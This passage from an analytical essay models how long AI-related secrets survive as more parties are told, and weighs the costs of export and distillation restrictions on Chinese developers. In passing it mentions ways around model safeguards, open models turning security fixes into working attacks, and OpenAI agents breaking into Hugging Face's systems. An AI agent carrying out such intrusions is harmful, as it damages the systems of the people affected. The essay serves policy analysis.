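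The evidence is still thin. One unnamed person said the safeguards were partly responsible for the delay, and large training runs are often late for technical reasons. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released on 23 November. A model as large as GLM-5.5 would also need a licence under China's own draft export rules, which gives Z.AI another reason to release a smaller one first, though Reuters' sources don't mention it. Z.AI says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm this, the delay will have set Z.AI back by less time than the late release date implies.

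Moonshot's case concerns only chips. The company expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. By the formula for release schedules, a 12-month interval would add three months to Moonshot's average gap, even if each new model were as close to the leader as the last. The national gap would grow by less, because other Chinese developers would release models in between.

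Neither company's delay is evidence about the effect of withholding research. A better test will be possible in 2027, when analysts can compare developers that the measures affect differently. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, so the rental rule should hurt it less than it hurts Moonshot. If both slow down equally, the cause is more likely to be defences against copying than limited access to chips, and the reverse is true if only Moonshot slows down.

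### How many recipients a secret can bear

The owner of a secret can't wait for that kind of evidence before deciding whom to tell. A simple model shows what the decision depends on. Suppose the owner shares the secret with $N$ recipients, each of whom leaks it at a rate of $p$ a year, and the excluded party rediscovers it at a rate of $r$ a year. A rate of 2 means that rediscovery takes six months on average. The chance that the secret survives for $t$ years, and its expected life $T$ in years, are

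$$P(t)=e^{-(Np+r)t},\qquad T=\frac{1}{Np+r}$$

If ten recipients each have a leak rate of 0.02 per year, or one leak in 50 years, and $r=2$, the secret lasts $1/2.2$ years, or about 5.5 months. An eleventh recipient shortens that by about a day and a half. If $r=0.1$, the secret lasts 3.3 years, and an eleventh recipient shortens that by about 76 days.

| Recipients | Rediscovery in 6 months on average ($r=2$) | Rediscovery in 10 years on average ($r=0.1$) |
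|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 10 years |
| 1 | 5.9 months | 8.3 years |
| 10 | 5.5 months | 3.3 years |
| 50 | 4 months | 11 months |

These are averages, and individual secrets vary widely. With ten recipients, a secret has an 11 per cent chance of lasting a full year if $r=2$ and a 74 per cent chance if $r=0.1$.

Sharing a secret halves its expected life when $Np=r$. With a leak rate of 0.02 per recipient, this takes 100 recipients in the fast case but only five in the slow case. One careless recipient with a leak rate of 0.2 shortens the secret's expected life as much as ten careful ones, so an owner may gain more by dropping the least careful recipient than by dropping several careful ones.

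The model assumes that rates stay constant over time, but leaks may come early. Meta's first LLaMA weights were on a public forum within a week of release. Rediscovery tends to come later, since even a skilled rival needs time to run experiments. If rediscovery always took exactly six months, the secret's expected life with ten recipients would be 5.7 months, and adding an eleventh would shorten it by less than a day.

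It also assumes that recipients leak independently. A single event, such as a break-in at a supplier they all use, could expose all ten at once. If this shared risk replaced their separate risks, so that all ten could leak only together, at a rate of 0.02 a year, the secret would last 8.3 years in the slow case instead of 3.3, because ten simultaneous leaks do no more harm than one. But a shared supplier usually adds a new risk. If it added 0.1 a year to the total, the secret would last 2.5 years, and replacing the supplier would help more than dropping a recipient.

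The model also works only if the excluded party can be treated as one group. This is reasonable for Chinese developers because, as the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) observes, once one of them has extracted an American AI model's skills, others can copy from that developer.

### Wide sharing and small circles

The choice between many recipients and few depends mainly on $r$, which an owner can only estimate from past cases. DeepSeek's R1 came 130 days after o1, a rate of about 2.8 per year. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that the open-weight model Llama-3-405B took more than a year to match GPT-4, so the rate there was below 1. These examples probably overstate the rate of rediscovery, because past cases leave out methods that no rival has found yet. Both also began with a public product, and the rate should be lower for an unannounced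 method that gives rivals no sign that it exists.

Sharing knowledge widely gives up little secrecy when rivals will soon have it anyway. One example is a way around a model's safeguards that several groups are close to finding. In the fast case, doubling the list from 10 recipients to 20 shortens the period of secrecy by two weeks, and 10 more developers could fix the flaw in that time.

Limiting knowledge to a small group is worth the drawbacks when others would take a long time to rediscover it and a leak would do lasting harm. Instructions for making a dangerous virus would qualify if no published work points to them. An efficient training method that relies on an unusual idea might also qualify.

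The company that halved its training costs is closer to the fast case. Its rival would make up for the missing method in about eight months through ordinary progress, as calculated at the start. This would end the advantage just as rediscovery would, so it can go into $r$ as a rate of 1.5. At a leak rate of 0.02, telling the two testing partners the whole method would shorten the eight-month lead by about six days, with no benefit, because the partners don't need the method. Losing six days would be worthwhile if a third party could use the method to find a serious fault in the model.

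The model measures only time, so it understates the danger of sharing weights, which a thief can use immediately and the owner can never take back.

### Costs that the formula leaves out

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, but only those with access to the best closed systems can use it. When the gap closes, attackers get the capability cheaply. AISI estimates that a long attack on a simulated network cost about \$85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and \$46 with GLM-5.2. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly \$1,000 each. Fixes made through early access, as in Project Glasswing, therefore have to reach users quickly.

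Open models can also help the defenders whom a restriction excludes. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that tools which stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos calls this overstated because a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a criminal gang can. That objection is a good reason to delay the release of dangerous capabilities, and also a reason to include hospitals, or the firms that protect them, among the early recipients.

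**The excluded party's own capacity.** The model treats $r$ as fixed, but a restriction can raise it, because a rival that can buy chips, data and model access has less reason to build its own. Beren expects that China could quickly build an industry of experts writing training data if it lost access to American models. Huawei's chips benefit from the same pressure, although its next chip will do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for NVIDIA's Rubin. If blocking distillation set Chinese developers back by IFP's figure of 6.5 months, and domestic substitutes later recovered half of that, the lasting gain would be about three months. Washington would also lose leverage, since it could no longer threaten to cut off what China had stopped needing.

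This drawback grows the longer a restriction lasts, so it's important to know when to stop. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a larger lead how far ahead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. Without one, officials can always justify another round of controls, and they can't tell whether extending the lead by three months is worth spurring the growth of a rival chip industry.

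**Lost outside scrutiny.** Each recipient who might leak a secret might also notice a mistake in it. Suppose each finds serious flaws in a safety method at a rate of 0.2 a year. Two recipients would take two and a half years on average to find one, and ten would take six months. In the fast case, going from two recipients to ten shortens the period of secrecy by only 13 days, so the owner gains the extra scrutiny with little loss. In the slow case, it shortens that period by almost four years, and the owner has to decide whether finding the flaw two years sooner is worth the loss. It may well be for a method that protects a widely used model, since people will rely on a safeguard that doesn't work until someone notices the flaw.
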